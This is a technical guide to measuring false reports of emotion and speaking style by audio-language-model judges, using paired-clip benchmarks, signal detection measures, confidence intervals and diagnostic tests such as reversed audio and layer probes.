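The main evidence comes from *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, June 2026), which uses 5,175 pairs of recordings that may differ in speaking style, speed, emphasis, or the speaker's age or gender. For each pair, the judge had to choose the clip that better met a stated requirement, such as whispering or stressing a particular word, or declare a tie. Six people also judged a sample of 50 pairs for each requirement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would get about 33%.

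| | Style, real difference | Style, tie | Emphasis, real difference | Emphasis, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 18.0 | 82.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o audio | 69.0 | 3.8 | 74.5 | 15.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 81.0 | 10.7 | 79.3 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.0 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 10.2 |

Gemini was nearly as accurate as people when the clips differed in style, but when they didn't, it still chose one of them more than 80% of the time. All five models in the study also somewhat favored either the first or the second clip.

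A missed tie shows a forced preference, which is weaker evidence of hallucinated perception than a reported emotion in a neutral clip. In half of the style ties, both clips had the required style, so the judge could not have reported a style that was absent. In the other half, neither clip had the style, but a judge that prefers the second clip for its whispering may mean only that it is quieter.

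The emphasis ties are more informative because neither speaker stressed the required word in any of them. Even in these ties, the judge's answer shows only a preference, so the better wording in the first table also includes a separate question about each clip.

Jeon and colleagues also found that Gemini's accuracy on style was 83.8 percent for pairs with the same transcript and 36.6 percent for pairs with different transcripts. People scored 86.0 and 85.3 percent. The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on the words when judging style.

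Gemini's drop probably overstates the effect of the words. The published averages imply that only about a quarter of the style pairs had matching transcripts. SpeechJudge, a model trained to compare how natural recordings sound, got 65.6 percent of those pairs right, though it recognized just 1.7 percent of all style ties. Most of those pairs must therefore have contained a real difference. If all of them did, Gemini's accuracy on real differences would have fallen only to about 74 percent when the words differed, and missed ties would account for the rest of the drop.

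### Playing one clip twice

Park and colleagues tested which position audio judges prefer by giving them two copies of the same recording. The judges had to answer "A" or "B", so a judge without a preference would choose the first copy half the time. With both copies joined into one file, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni Thinking always chose the first, while GPT-Audio chose it 10 percent of the time.

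A judge with a fixed preference may still be able to hear differences. In another test with joined files, Audio Flamingo 3 identified the angry clip in 95 percent of trials that paired an angry voice with a neutral one. Qwen3-Omni Thinking again chose the same position every time.

Park and colleagues required the judge to choose between identical recordings, so their results can show whether it favors the first or second position, but not whether it describes differences that don't exist. The same pairs would test for hallucinated perception if the judge could declare a tie and were asked whether the recordings differ and, if so, how.

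> You will hear two recordings. The voices may or may not sound different. Does one sound warmer? Answer "1", "2" or "no difference". If you report any difference, describe it in one sentence.

The tester can pair each of the 100 neutral clips with itself. Suppose the judge picks one copy as better in 40 pairs, and in 25 of those it describes a difference in the voice, such as a livelier rise at the end. All 25 descriptions are false because both recordings are the same file, so the tester doesn't need a listening panel or a pitch curve to check them. The other 15 choices may only reflect a bias toward the first or second position.

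An equal number of pairs should contain a real difference, such as a neutral and a warm reading of one sentence by the same speaker. Otherwise a judge could pass by always answering "no difference". The format should also match how the judge is normally used, because the format can change its answers. When GPT-Audio received the two copies as separate files, it chose the first copy 33 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

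This test catches only invented differences. A judge that called both copies equally thrilled would pass, so it still needs testing on single clips.

### Scoring open descriptions

An open question suggests no particular emotion, but the tester then has to find the false claims in free text. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for finding them automatically. It counts a reported attribute of speaking style as hallucinated if the speech contradicts it or does not support it.

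Three text models compare each description with a written record of the clip. The record includes the speaker's gender, accent, pitch and speed, the background noise, and any emotion that annotators assigned. The models score each description from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means minor embellishments at most, while a single severe error, such as describing joy when the record lists disgust, should raise the score to 7 or 8. Each model scores every description three times, and the benchmark reports the average.

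On 434 clips, the average hallucination score was 7.00 for Qwen2-Audio, 5.14 for GPT-Audio and 3.86 for Qwen3-Omni. MERaLiON-AudioLLM had the lowest score of the tested models, 1.26, but its descriptions tied for the worst match with the records, so a low hallucination score doesn't guarantee that a model describes voices well.

The method's main weakness is that the text models never hear the recording. Their instructions also treat phrases such as "her voice carries warmth" as acceptable embellishment unless the record contradicts them. For a neutral clip, that phrase would be the kind of false report a tester is looking for. Cautious wording can also let a false claim go undetected. When Chandra and colleagues worded planted errors with phrases such as "may suggest", the hallucination score did not consistently penalize the errors.

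Incomplete records may cause the opposite error, because a text model cannot confirm a true detail that the record omits. On a second set of recordings with less detailed records, Voxtral Small's average rose from 1.99 to 6.45. The recordings were also different, so the records may not explain the whole increase.

Chandra and colleagues checked part of their method with people. Thirteen listeners heard clips and chose the better of two descriptions, and their majority choice agreed with the text models on 85.9 percent of pairs. This study tested a different score, which measures how well a description matches the record, so it doesn't show that the hallucination score agrees with what people hear.

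Even the benchmark's reference descriptions can contain unsupported claims. A text model wrote them from the records, with instructions to infer emotion from the transcript and, ideally, to describe how the pitch moves. For one clip, it described "a rising pitch contour", although the record gave only the speaker's average pitch. Its summaries of the 434 test clips received an almost perfect hallucination score of 0.22.

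A more cautious prompt can reduce the number of claims to check. Some of the benchmark's instructions require the model to fill in a form with fixed fields and enter "null" for anything it cannot justify. But not every model can use such a form. Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 7.26 out of 10 for following instructions to write ordinary prose, but 3.34 for filling in fields.

Neutral control clips make scoring much easier because any claim that the voice is expressive is false. A text model only has to find such claims, not judge whether they are true. "Her voice carries warmth" counts as a false report, but "she is thanking a friend" does not, because it concerns the words. To measure how many claims the model misses, two people can label a sample of 200 descriptions by the same rule. Claims about pitch need to be counted separately and checked against the pitch curve.

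## Measuring the false-alarm rate

A tester who knows what each control clip contains can count the judge's correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a tester gives a judge 200 neutral clips and 200 expressive ones, and asks whether the voice in each clip expresses an emotion.

| | Judge reports emotion | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 200 expressive clips | 170 hits | 30 misses |
| 200 neutral clips | 60 false alarms | 140 correct rejections |

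The judge reports emotion in 170 of the 200 expressive clips, a hit rate of 0.85, and in 60 of the 200 neutral clips, a false-alarm rate of 0.30. Any reported emotion counts as a hit, even if the judge calls an angry voice sad. The tester should therefore report separately how often the label is right. The tester also needs a fixed rule for "cannot tell" answers. If 40 of the 140 correct rejections had been "cannot tell", the false-alarm rate would be 0.30 with those clips included and 0.375 (60/160) with them excluded. Either rule works if the tester states it and applies it to the expressive clips too.

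### Why accuracy misleads

The judge in the example is right on 310 of 400 clips, or 77.5 percent. That figure depends on the mix of clips as well as on the judge. With 320 neutral clips and 80 expressive ones, the same two rates would give 73 percent. On that mix, a judge that always answered "neutral" would score 80 percent and have no false alarms, without using the recordings.

Some real judges come close to this. Luo and colleagues played 100 excerpts to both judges and human listeners, half of them in a neutral voice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.3 and Qwen2.5-Omni answered "neutral" for all 100, so each was right half the time with a false-alarm rate of zero.

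Two models with equal accuracy can also make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text models call an external tool when they should. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

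The F1 score, another common summary, combines the share of target clips that a model finds with the share of its positive reports that are correct. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Qwen3-Omni detected sarcasm in sitcom lines, first from the transcript and then from the transcript and recording together. Adding the recording raised F1 by 2.7 points, even though the model made more errors in total. As a share of all clips, missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 9.8 points.

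Lowering a judge's false-alarm rate can likewise lower its hit rate. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had the text model Qwen2.5-32B compare written answers of equal quality. The model preferred one answer in 25.8 percent of comparisons, and a stricter prompt lowered this to zero. But when one answer was slightly better, the stricter prompt also led the model to declare ties, so it picked the better answer only 50 percent of the time, down from 94 percent.

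### Separating sensitivity from response bias

Signal detection theory uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to measure how well a judge distinguishes clips with emotion from clips without it, separately from how readily it reports emotion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how the theory helped explain why radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. Some needed less evidence than others to report disease.

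Signal detection theory assumes that every clip gives the judge some evidence of emotion. The amount varies from clip to clip, but is higher on average for expressive clips than for neutral ones. The judge answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the judge has to get better at telling the two kinds of clip apart.

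The calculation uses a function, z, that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the familiar bell shape with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. z(p) is the point on that curve with a proportion p of the area below it. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel the function is NORMSINV. Sensitivity and response bias are then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

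c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

In the example, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.56 and c is about −0.26. The average expressive clip gives 1.56 standard deviations more evidence of emotion than the average neutral one. The criterion is 0.26 standard deviations below the midpoint between those averages, so the judge leans toward reporting emotion. A positive c would mean it leans toward "neutral".

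A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the clips apart. A judge that guessed at random among three emotions and "neutral" would have a d′ of 0 and a c of about −0.67.

Applying the formulas to the *VocalAffectBench* results described earlier gives a different assessment of the six systems than the published accuracy does. Accuracy requires the right emotion label, whereas d′ and c here concern only whether a system reported any emotion.

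| System | Accuracy on all clips (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inworld | 28.6 | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| Hume | 38.0 | 1.62 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Voxtral Small | 34.3 | 0.96 | −0.54 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 27.9 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 37.9 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Inworld and GPT-Realtime-2 have nearly the same accuracy, and both often answered "neutral". But Inworld separated emotional from neutral clips much better, and its low accuracy partly reflects a high criterion for reporting emotion. Its d′ is a rough estimate because there were only 40 neutral clips and Inworld had one false alarm. A second would have lowered its d′ to 1.33.

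Both d′ and c depend on the clips as well as the judge. In the test by Luo and colleagues, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite recognized all 96 clips of strongly acted anger and had no false alarms on 96 neutral ones, which gives a d′ of about 5.1 after a standard correction for perfect scores. On the excerpts with mild frustration, its d′ was 0. The clips affect c because it is measured from the midpoint between the two kinds. If the tester in the example used stronger performances and the hit rate rose to 0.98, c would move from −0.26 to −0.76, even though the judge treated the neutral clips as before. Comparing c between judges therefore requires testing them on the same clips.

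Comparing c (response bias) between judges requires giving them the same prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how language models judge whether a text was written by AI. Reversing the order of the answer options changed c by 0.78 on average, but d′ (sensitivity) by only 0.16. A preference for a particular answer word can also shift c. Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "No" meant "act", and found that four of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mostly because they preferred to answer "No". Someone testing an audio judge can check for the same preference by sometimes asking "Is the voice free of emotion?"

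### What the pooled rate hides

The 30 percent false-alarm rate averages two very different groups. Half of the 200 neutral clips have neutral words and half have emotional words, to expose a judge that relies on the transcript. The next table splits the expressive clips the same way.

| Voice | Words | Clips reported as emotional | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 6 of 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
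| Neutral | Emotional | 54 of 100 | 44% to 63% |
| Expressive | Neutral | 72 of 100 | 63% to 80% |
| Expressive | Emotional | 98 of 100 | 93% to 99% |

The pooled false-alarm rate of about 30 percent depends on the tester's choice to use equal numbers of neutral and emotional sentences, and no group has a rate near it. With 180 neutral sentences and 20 emotional ones, the pooled rate would have been about 11 percent.

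Pooling also distorts d′. The pooled value is 1.56, but d′ is 2.14 for clips with neutral words and 1.95 for clips with emotional words. The criterion c falls from 0.49 with neutral words to −1.08 with emotional words. The judge distinguishes the voices about equally well in both groups, but it is much more likely to report emotion when the words are emotional. Pooling makes this shift in c look like lower sensitivity.

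A change in c doesn't show where in the model the words act. They might lower the threshold for answering yes or add the same amount of evidence to every clip, and both would produce the same hit and false-alarm rates.

A false-alarm rate can mislead when it pools different kinds of input. In an extreme case, Usami and colleagues asked the text model Llama-3.1-8B to compare two identical answers, and it preferred one of them in 80 of 120 trials, or 67 percent. All 80 errors came from pairs of empty or blank answers, and the model correctly declared a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text.

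### How many positive reports are correct

Someone using the judge usually wants to know how likely a report of emotion is to be true. That depends on how common expressive voices are. If *b* is the share of real clips that are expressive,

share of reports that are correct = b · H / [b · H + (1 − b) · F]

where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 percent of a company's calls are expressive. Of 1,000 calls, the judge reports emotion in 170 of the 200 expressive ones and 240 of the 800 neutral ones. Only 170 of its 410 reports, or 41 percent, are correct. On the control clips, where half the voices were expressive, the figure was 74 percent.

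The share of correct reports also depends on the callers' words. With the same 20 percent of expressive voices, 75 percent of reports would be correct if every caller used neutral words, and 31 percent if every caller used emotional words. The same judge's reports could therefore be much less reliable on a complaints line than on a booking line.

### How false alarms distort comparisons between systems

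Developers often use a judge to compare speech systems by the share of clips that sound expressive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true share and the share that an imperfect judge reports. In the terms used here, it is

reported share = F + (H − F) · true share

If system A sounds expressive in 60 percent of its clips and system B in 40 percent, the judge in the example reports 63 and 52 percent. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11 because H − F is 0.55. A tester needs about 3.3 times as many clips to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence. The judge also overstates the share for any system whose true share is below 67 percent, and it would report 30 percent for a system that never sounded expressive.

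This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. If they depend on the words, the system with more emotional scripts gets an undeserved advantage. Suppose both systems sound expressive in 40 percent of clips, but 80 percent of A's scripts are emotional and only 20 percent of B's are. With the error rates for each kind of wording, the judge would report expressive speech in 64 percent of A's clips and 40 percent of B's. Even if B sounded expressive in 50 percent of clips and A in only 30 percent, the judge would still rate A higher, at 59 percent to B's 46.

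Such reversals happen in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used text judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on one judge's raw verdicts and 11.5 points lower on another's. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. For the first judge, the difference between the hit and false-alarm rates was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

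If both speech systems read the same scripts, neither gains an advantage from emotional wording. The tester should still measure the error rates separately for each system, since a judge may also respond differently to their voices. The tester can also use these rates to adjust the scores, but the adjustment becomes unstable when H − F is small.

### How many clips to use

The 95% intervals in the table above come from Wilson's formula. For an observed rate *p* in *n* clips, the limits are

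{p + u²/2n ± u √[p(1 − p)/n + u²/4n²]} / (1 + u²/n), with u = 1.96

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n], is less reliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the share of these intervals that contain the true rate varies erratically, and recommended Wilson's interval, among others, for small samples. If there are no false alarms, the familiar formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, however few clips the tester used.

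In fact, a judge with no false alarms in 50 clips could still have a rate near 6 percent. If the true rate were 5.8 percent, the chance of 50 clips without an error would be 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. The general upper limit, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Neutral clips, none reported as emotional | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
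| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Wilson's two-sided interval is slightly wider and reaches 7.1 percent for 50 clips. Whichever limit the tester uses, each kind of wording needs enough clips of its own. Measuring a rate near 30 percent takes about 320 clips for a margin of 5 points either way, or about 80 clips for a margin of 10 points. The uncertainty carries over to d′, which in the example has an interval of roughly 1.28 to 1.84.

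**Clips from the same speaker or sentence are not independent.** If one speaker's ordinary voice sounds tense to the judge, all of that speaker's clips may produce false alarms. With *m* clips per speaker and a correlation of ρ between the judge's answers to them, the effective number of clips is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 200 neutral clips came from 20 speakers with ten clips each, and ρ were 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 71 independent clips. The interval around 30 percent would widen from 24–37 to 21–41 percent. Using more speakers with fewer clips each would narrow the interval more than adding clips from the same speakers.

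The tester can estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing speakers at random with replacement, keeping each speaker's clips together, recalculating the rate, and repeating this several thousand times. If different speakers say the same sentences, the tester should resample the sentences too. Luo and colleagues allowed for repeated items in this way when they analyzed 1,000 answers from human listeners. The listeners were right 65.3 percent of the time, with an interval of 61.1 to 69.5. Treating all the answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 62.4 to 68.2, as if the study had twice as much information as it did.

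### Repeated runs

A judge can give different answers to the same clip, so the tester should run each clip several times. Five runs on 200 clips produce 1,000 answers, but the tester still has only 200 clips as evidence of how the judge handles new recordings. In the Llama test, the 80 errors came from two prompts, each repeated 40 times.

Repeated runs show what kind of error the judge makes. A 30 percent false-alarm rate could mean that the judge reports emotion in the same 30 percent of clips every time, or that it has a 30 percent chance of doing so for every clip. Taking the majority of five answers would leave the rate at 30 percent in the first case but lower it to about 16 percent in the second. The tester should therefore report how many clips received mixed answers, along with the average rate. Fiedler recommends stating whether an uncertainty interval covers variation between runs,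 between test items or both.

The settings have to stay fixed across runs. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) varied temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, for three text models answering factual questions. Temperature changed sensitivity as well as response bias, although it was expected to change only response bias.

### Graded scores and the assumptions behind d′

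Many audio judges give a score instead of a yes or no. The tester can choose a cutoff to turn the scores into hit and false-alarm rates, but trying every cutoff gives more information. Suppose the judge in the example had rated how emotional each voice sounded from 1 to 5, with ratings of 3 or more corresponding to its yes answers. The last column again assumes that 20 percent of real clips are expressive.

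| Ratings counted as yes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.39 | −0.95 | 28% |
| 3 to 5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.26 | 41% |
| 4 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.56 | 0.39 | 58% |
| 5 only | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 71% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen expressive clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means no sensitivity, and 1 means perfect separation. Joining the points in the example with straight lines gives an area of 0.84.

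Ratings also let us test the assumptions behind d′. d′ is independent of response bias only if the evidence is normally distributed for both kinds of clip, with the same variance. If so, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) gives a straight line with a slope of 1, and d′ is the same at every cutoff. The slope in the example is close to this, at 1.01. We can't run this test on yes-or-no answers, because they give only one point.

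The assumptions behind d′ often fail. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with invented ratings in which the evidence varies more widely on trials without a signal. Depending on the cutoff, d′ ranges from 0.84 to 1.86, although all the ratings come from the same person. Cacioli found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for the three text models, so the evidence varied more widely for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Audio judges may well show a similar pattern, because expressive performances usually range from mild to strong, while neutral clips are more alike.

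When the slope is far from 1, the tester should report the area under the curve instead of d′. A version of the area that allows for unequal spread is

A_z = Φ[intercept / √(1 + slope²)]

Here Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The intercept and slope describe the line through the z values. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend fitting this line with specialized software, since ordinary regression assumes that only one of the two rates contains sampling error. If the judge gives only yes-or-no answers, the tester should report both rates for each kind of wording and treat d′ as approximate. If one judge has more hits and fewer false alarms than another on the same clips, the rates alone are enough to show that it did better.

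Rates of exactly 0 or 1 need an adjustment, because z is infinite there. A common one adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of clips of each kind. Even with the adjustment, a few clips can change d′ considerably. On the excerpts that Luo and colleagues used, just two false alarms and no hits among 100 excerpts gave Gemini 3.8 Flash a d′ of −0.68, which would otherwise suggest that it confused the two voices.

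### Comparing the judge with listeners

The judge's d′ and c, like its false-alarm rate, are compared with the listening panel's. Suppose the panel's false-alarm rates are 6 percent with neutral words and 18 percent with emotional words, and its hit rate is 80 percent. The judge's overall hit rate is higher, at 85 percent, but its d′ is lower, at 1.56 compared with the panel's 2.02, so its extra hits come from a greater readiness to report emotion.

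Comparing false-alarm rates alone can make a worse judge look better. In the frustration study, the listeners had far more false alarms than any of the eight models, but their d′ was 0.81, while none of the models scored above 0.

The comparison should use individual listeners' answers, because a majority vote would cancel out many of the listeners' mistakes but none of the judge's. Pooling answers from listeners who differ in response bias can also lower the panel's d′, just as pooling two kinds of wording lowered the judge's. If each listener has heard enough clips, the tester can calculate d′ for each person and see where the judge falls in the range. With only 20 clips of each kind per person, one answer changes a rate by 5 percentage points, so individual d′ values will be too rough to rank the judge precisely.

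## Finding which part of the judge fails

A judge that reports joy in a joyful sentence spoken in a flat voice has failed the control test, but its false-alarm rate doesn't show where the error arises. The encoder or adapter may have discarded the acoustic detail that separates a flat voice from a joyful one. The language model may have received that detail and based its answer on the words anyway. Or the judge may recognize the flat voice when asked about it directly and still give the clip a high score for warmth.

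The right fix depends on which part of the judge fails. No prompt can restore detail that the encoder has discarded, and a better encoder won't help if the language model doesn't use the encoder's output. The tester can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the input at a time and, if the model's weights are public, by examining its internal vectors.

| Test | What the tester does | How to read the result |
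|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Supplies the words in writing and no recording | If the false report remains, the words are enough to produce it |
| No recording or transcript | Asks the question alone | Any emotion in the answer comes from the question or from habit |
| Silence | Plays a silent clip | Any description of a voice is false |
| Reversed audio | Plays the clip backward | If the false report disappears, the words probably caused it |
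| Same words, two voices | Plays a neutral and an expressive reading | If the answers are the same, the voice isn't affecting the verdict |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on the model's internal vectors | If it succeeds, the acoustic detail has reached that layer |

### Removing the recording

The easiest test is to give the judge the written transcript with the usual question and answer options. In the previous section's example, the judge reported emotion in 54 of 100 neutral clips with emotional words. If it also reports emotion for 50 of those 54 when given only the transcripts, the words alone can produce most of the false reports. If it does so for only five and answers "cannot tell" for the rest, something in the recordings contributes, perhaps because the judge mistakes some speakers' ordinary voices for tense ones. The tester should compare the answers sentence by sentence,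 since equal totals could come from different clips.

Leaving out the transcript as well as the audio shows how much the question contributes. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models this way in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, using three benchmarks of speech, music and everyday sounds. Without any audio, the models kept 60 to 72 percent of their scores. One question asked for the source of "the moo sound", which can be answered from the wording alone. The last column of the table gives the share of the original score that random guessing would have kept.

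| Benchmark | Score with audio | Score without audio | Share kept | Share kept by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6 | 44.6 | 65% | 36% |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 61% | 44% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0 | 36.0 | 72% | 52% |

Much of what the models kept was therefore due to chance. Counting only the part of each score above guessing, they kept 29 to 45 percent. That is still enough to make a high score on a general audio benchmark poor evidence that a judge uses the recording. But these benchmarks don't measure false reports about voices, and questions about speech were among those that depended most on the audio.

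Foo and colleagues removed the audio instead of replacing it with silence because earlier research had found that silence can change a model's answers. If the judging software won't run without a recording, the tester can use silence but should try clips of several lengths. Silent clips are also a simple control, because any warmth a judge reports in one must be hallucinated.

Another option is to replace the sound with equivalent text. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a recording and a transcript with one wrong detail, such as "five cats" where the speaker said "three cats". The prompt told them to answer from what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong transcript in 16.6 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2 percent. Billa then replaced the recording with an automatic transcript that had the detail right, so the models chose between two texts. The rates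 fell to 1.6 and 0.9 percent.

The models answered 97 and 93 percent of the questions correctly from the audio alone, so they could understand the recordings, but they gave the same information less weight when it arrived as sound. The test was about spoken words, so it supports a similar explanation for tone of voice only by analogy.

The tester also has to separate the effect of the spoken words from the effect of the prompt. Xiong and colleagues tested their seven models with conflicting words in the recording, with a misleading prompt, and with both. Qwen3-Omni named the emotion in the voice correctly in 6.0 percent of clips when the spoken words conflicted with it, in 25.9 percent when only the prompt was misleading, and in 0.1 percent when both were. For SALMONN, an older open model, the figures were 9.8, 1.5 and 0 percent. SALMONN was less accurate with the misleading prompt than with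 the conflicting words, and the reverse was true of Qwen3-Omni, so rewriting the prompt would be a more promising first step for SALMONN than for Qwen3-Omni.

### Speakers who misdescribe their own voices

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, ICML 2026) applied several of these tests to one set of recordings. Its benchmark, VoxParadox, contains 2,000 synthetic clips in which speakers make false statements about how they sound. A speaker whose pitch is falling might say "I am currently speaking with a rising tone," and one with an elderly voice might claim to be a child. The clips are divided evenly among ten tasks. Four concern the speaker's age, gender, emotion and intonation. Four ask the model to compare pitch, volume, speed or vocal range across three versions of a sentence, and two involve counting speakers or matching clips from the same person. Every question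 is multiple choice, and the options include both the true answer and the one the words suggest.

The researchers controlled the voice directly where they could. They specified the synthesizer's pitch curve for intonation and altered copies of a single recording for the comparisons. Emotion was harder to control, so they requested each emotion from a synthesizer, played the clips backward to a specialist classifier to keep the words from influencing it, and kept only the clips it labeled with the intended emotion.

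On average across 12 models, 64.3 percent of answers followed the words and 15.3 percent matched the sound. The table shows six of the models, all from 2025 or earlier. Every figure is a percentage, and the first two columns of figures cover all ten tasks.

| Model | Followed the words | Matched the sound | Correct on emotion | Correct on intonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 81.6 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
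| Qwen3-Omni | 80.7 | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.6 | 19.0 | 79.0 | 5.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68.5 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.5 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 19.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 0.0 | 38.5 |

Some of the clips are hard for people too. On a sample of 20 clips per task, 80.9 percent of people's answers matched the sound overall, but only 60.9 percent did for emotion and 56.2 percent for intonation. GPT-4o audio scored 0.5 percent on intonation, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. Unclear clips can't explain a score that low, so something must have consistently led the model to choose wrong answers.

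The intonation results are better evidence of hallucinated perception than the emotion results. The sample emotion question is about how the speaker feels, not how the voice sounds, so a judge could reasonably answer it from the words. The intonation question is about the sentence "in the audio", so a judge should answer it from the sound.

Neither result gives a false-alarm rate for ordinary speech. People rarely announce their own intonation, and such a statement may mislead a model more than a sentence like "I can't believe we won". Some of the emotion clips pair a neutral voice with a claim of anger, but Pang and colleagues don't report results for these separately.

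### Playing the speech backward

Reversing a recording makes the words unintelligible but leaves average pitch, loudness and much of the voice quality unchanged. Pang and colleagues reversed all the VoxParadox clips and tested seven models again. Because reversal turns a rise into a fall, they also reversed the answers to questions that depend on the order of sounds. All figures in the table are percentages.

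| Model | Matched the sound, normal | Matched the sound, reversed | Followed the words, normal | Followed the words, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 8.6 | 43.9 | 81.6 | 25.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.0 | 41.2 | 69.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7 | 39.9 | 60.5 | 21.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4 | 38.8 | 68.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.9 | 35.0 | 70.3 | 23.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 29.8 | 30.1 |

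The researchers conclude that the models can use acoustic evidence once the misleading words are gone, but the improvement overstates how well they use it. If the gender question has two options and the others have four, as in the published examples, guessing would be right about 27.5 percent of the time. More than half of GPT-4o audio's 35-point gain could therefore come from guessing instead of following the misleading words. The remaining 16 points suggest that some acoustic detail affects its answers.

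To use this test on a judge, the tester should reverse neutral and joyful readings of the same joyful sentences. If the judge stops reporting joy in the neutral clips but still reports it in the joyful ones, the words probably caused the false reports. If it stops reporting joy in both, it may be unable to interpret reversed speech. A listening panel should also hear the reversed clips, because sounds that normally fade swell and break off when reversed, which may make a neutral speaker seem agitated.

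### Looking for the voice inside the model

Tests that change the input can show that the words influence the judge's answer more than the sound does, but not whether the acoustic detail was available to the language model. To help find out, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the recording, such as rising or falling pitch, from the vectors in one layer of the model. The model itself stays unchanged. If the probe predicts the property accurately in new clips, that layer contains the information in a usable form.

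Pang and colleagues probed Audio Flamingo 3 at every second layer, from the start of the encoder to the end of the language model. They averaged each layer's vectors over the clip and trained a separate probe for each task. In each of ten rounds, they trained each probe on 90% of the clips and tested it on the rest.

The results support two of the possible causes. For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, probes on the encoder's early or middle layers did better than probes on its last layer, whose output normally goes to the language model. Accuracy often dropped again at the adapter, which passes the vectors to the language model. Some acoustic detail is evidently lost before it reaches the language model, as one might expect with an encoder trained mainly to transcribe words. But even inside the language model, probes did far better than the model's own answers on every task. When the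 task was to match clips from one speaker, the probes became more accurate in the later layers, while the model's answers remained poor.

The pattern does not depend on one model or one kind of probe. Qwen2-Audio showed both the loss and the gap, and the simplest probe, which only weighs and adds the numbers in a vector, did about as well as more complex ones. CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions, did not lose acoustic detail in its later layers. The researchers suggest that this may explain why Audio Flamingo 2, which uses such an encoder, followed the words much less than the other models. Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy gives this idea little support, because it comes largely from a score of 99 percent on gender. On the other nine tasks, the model averaged 23 percent, slightly below guessing.

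The VoxParadox emotion probes could also have learned to predict the voice from the words. The researchers paired happy with sad and angry with neutral as opposites, so a speaker who claims to be happy should always sound sad. The same problem applies to gender. Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural recordings from VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity speech, where no such rule exists. Many tasks again showed a gap between the probes and the model's answers, so the words can't explain the whole gap.

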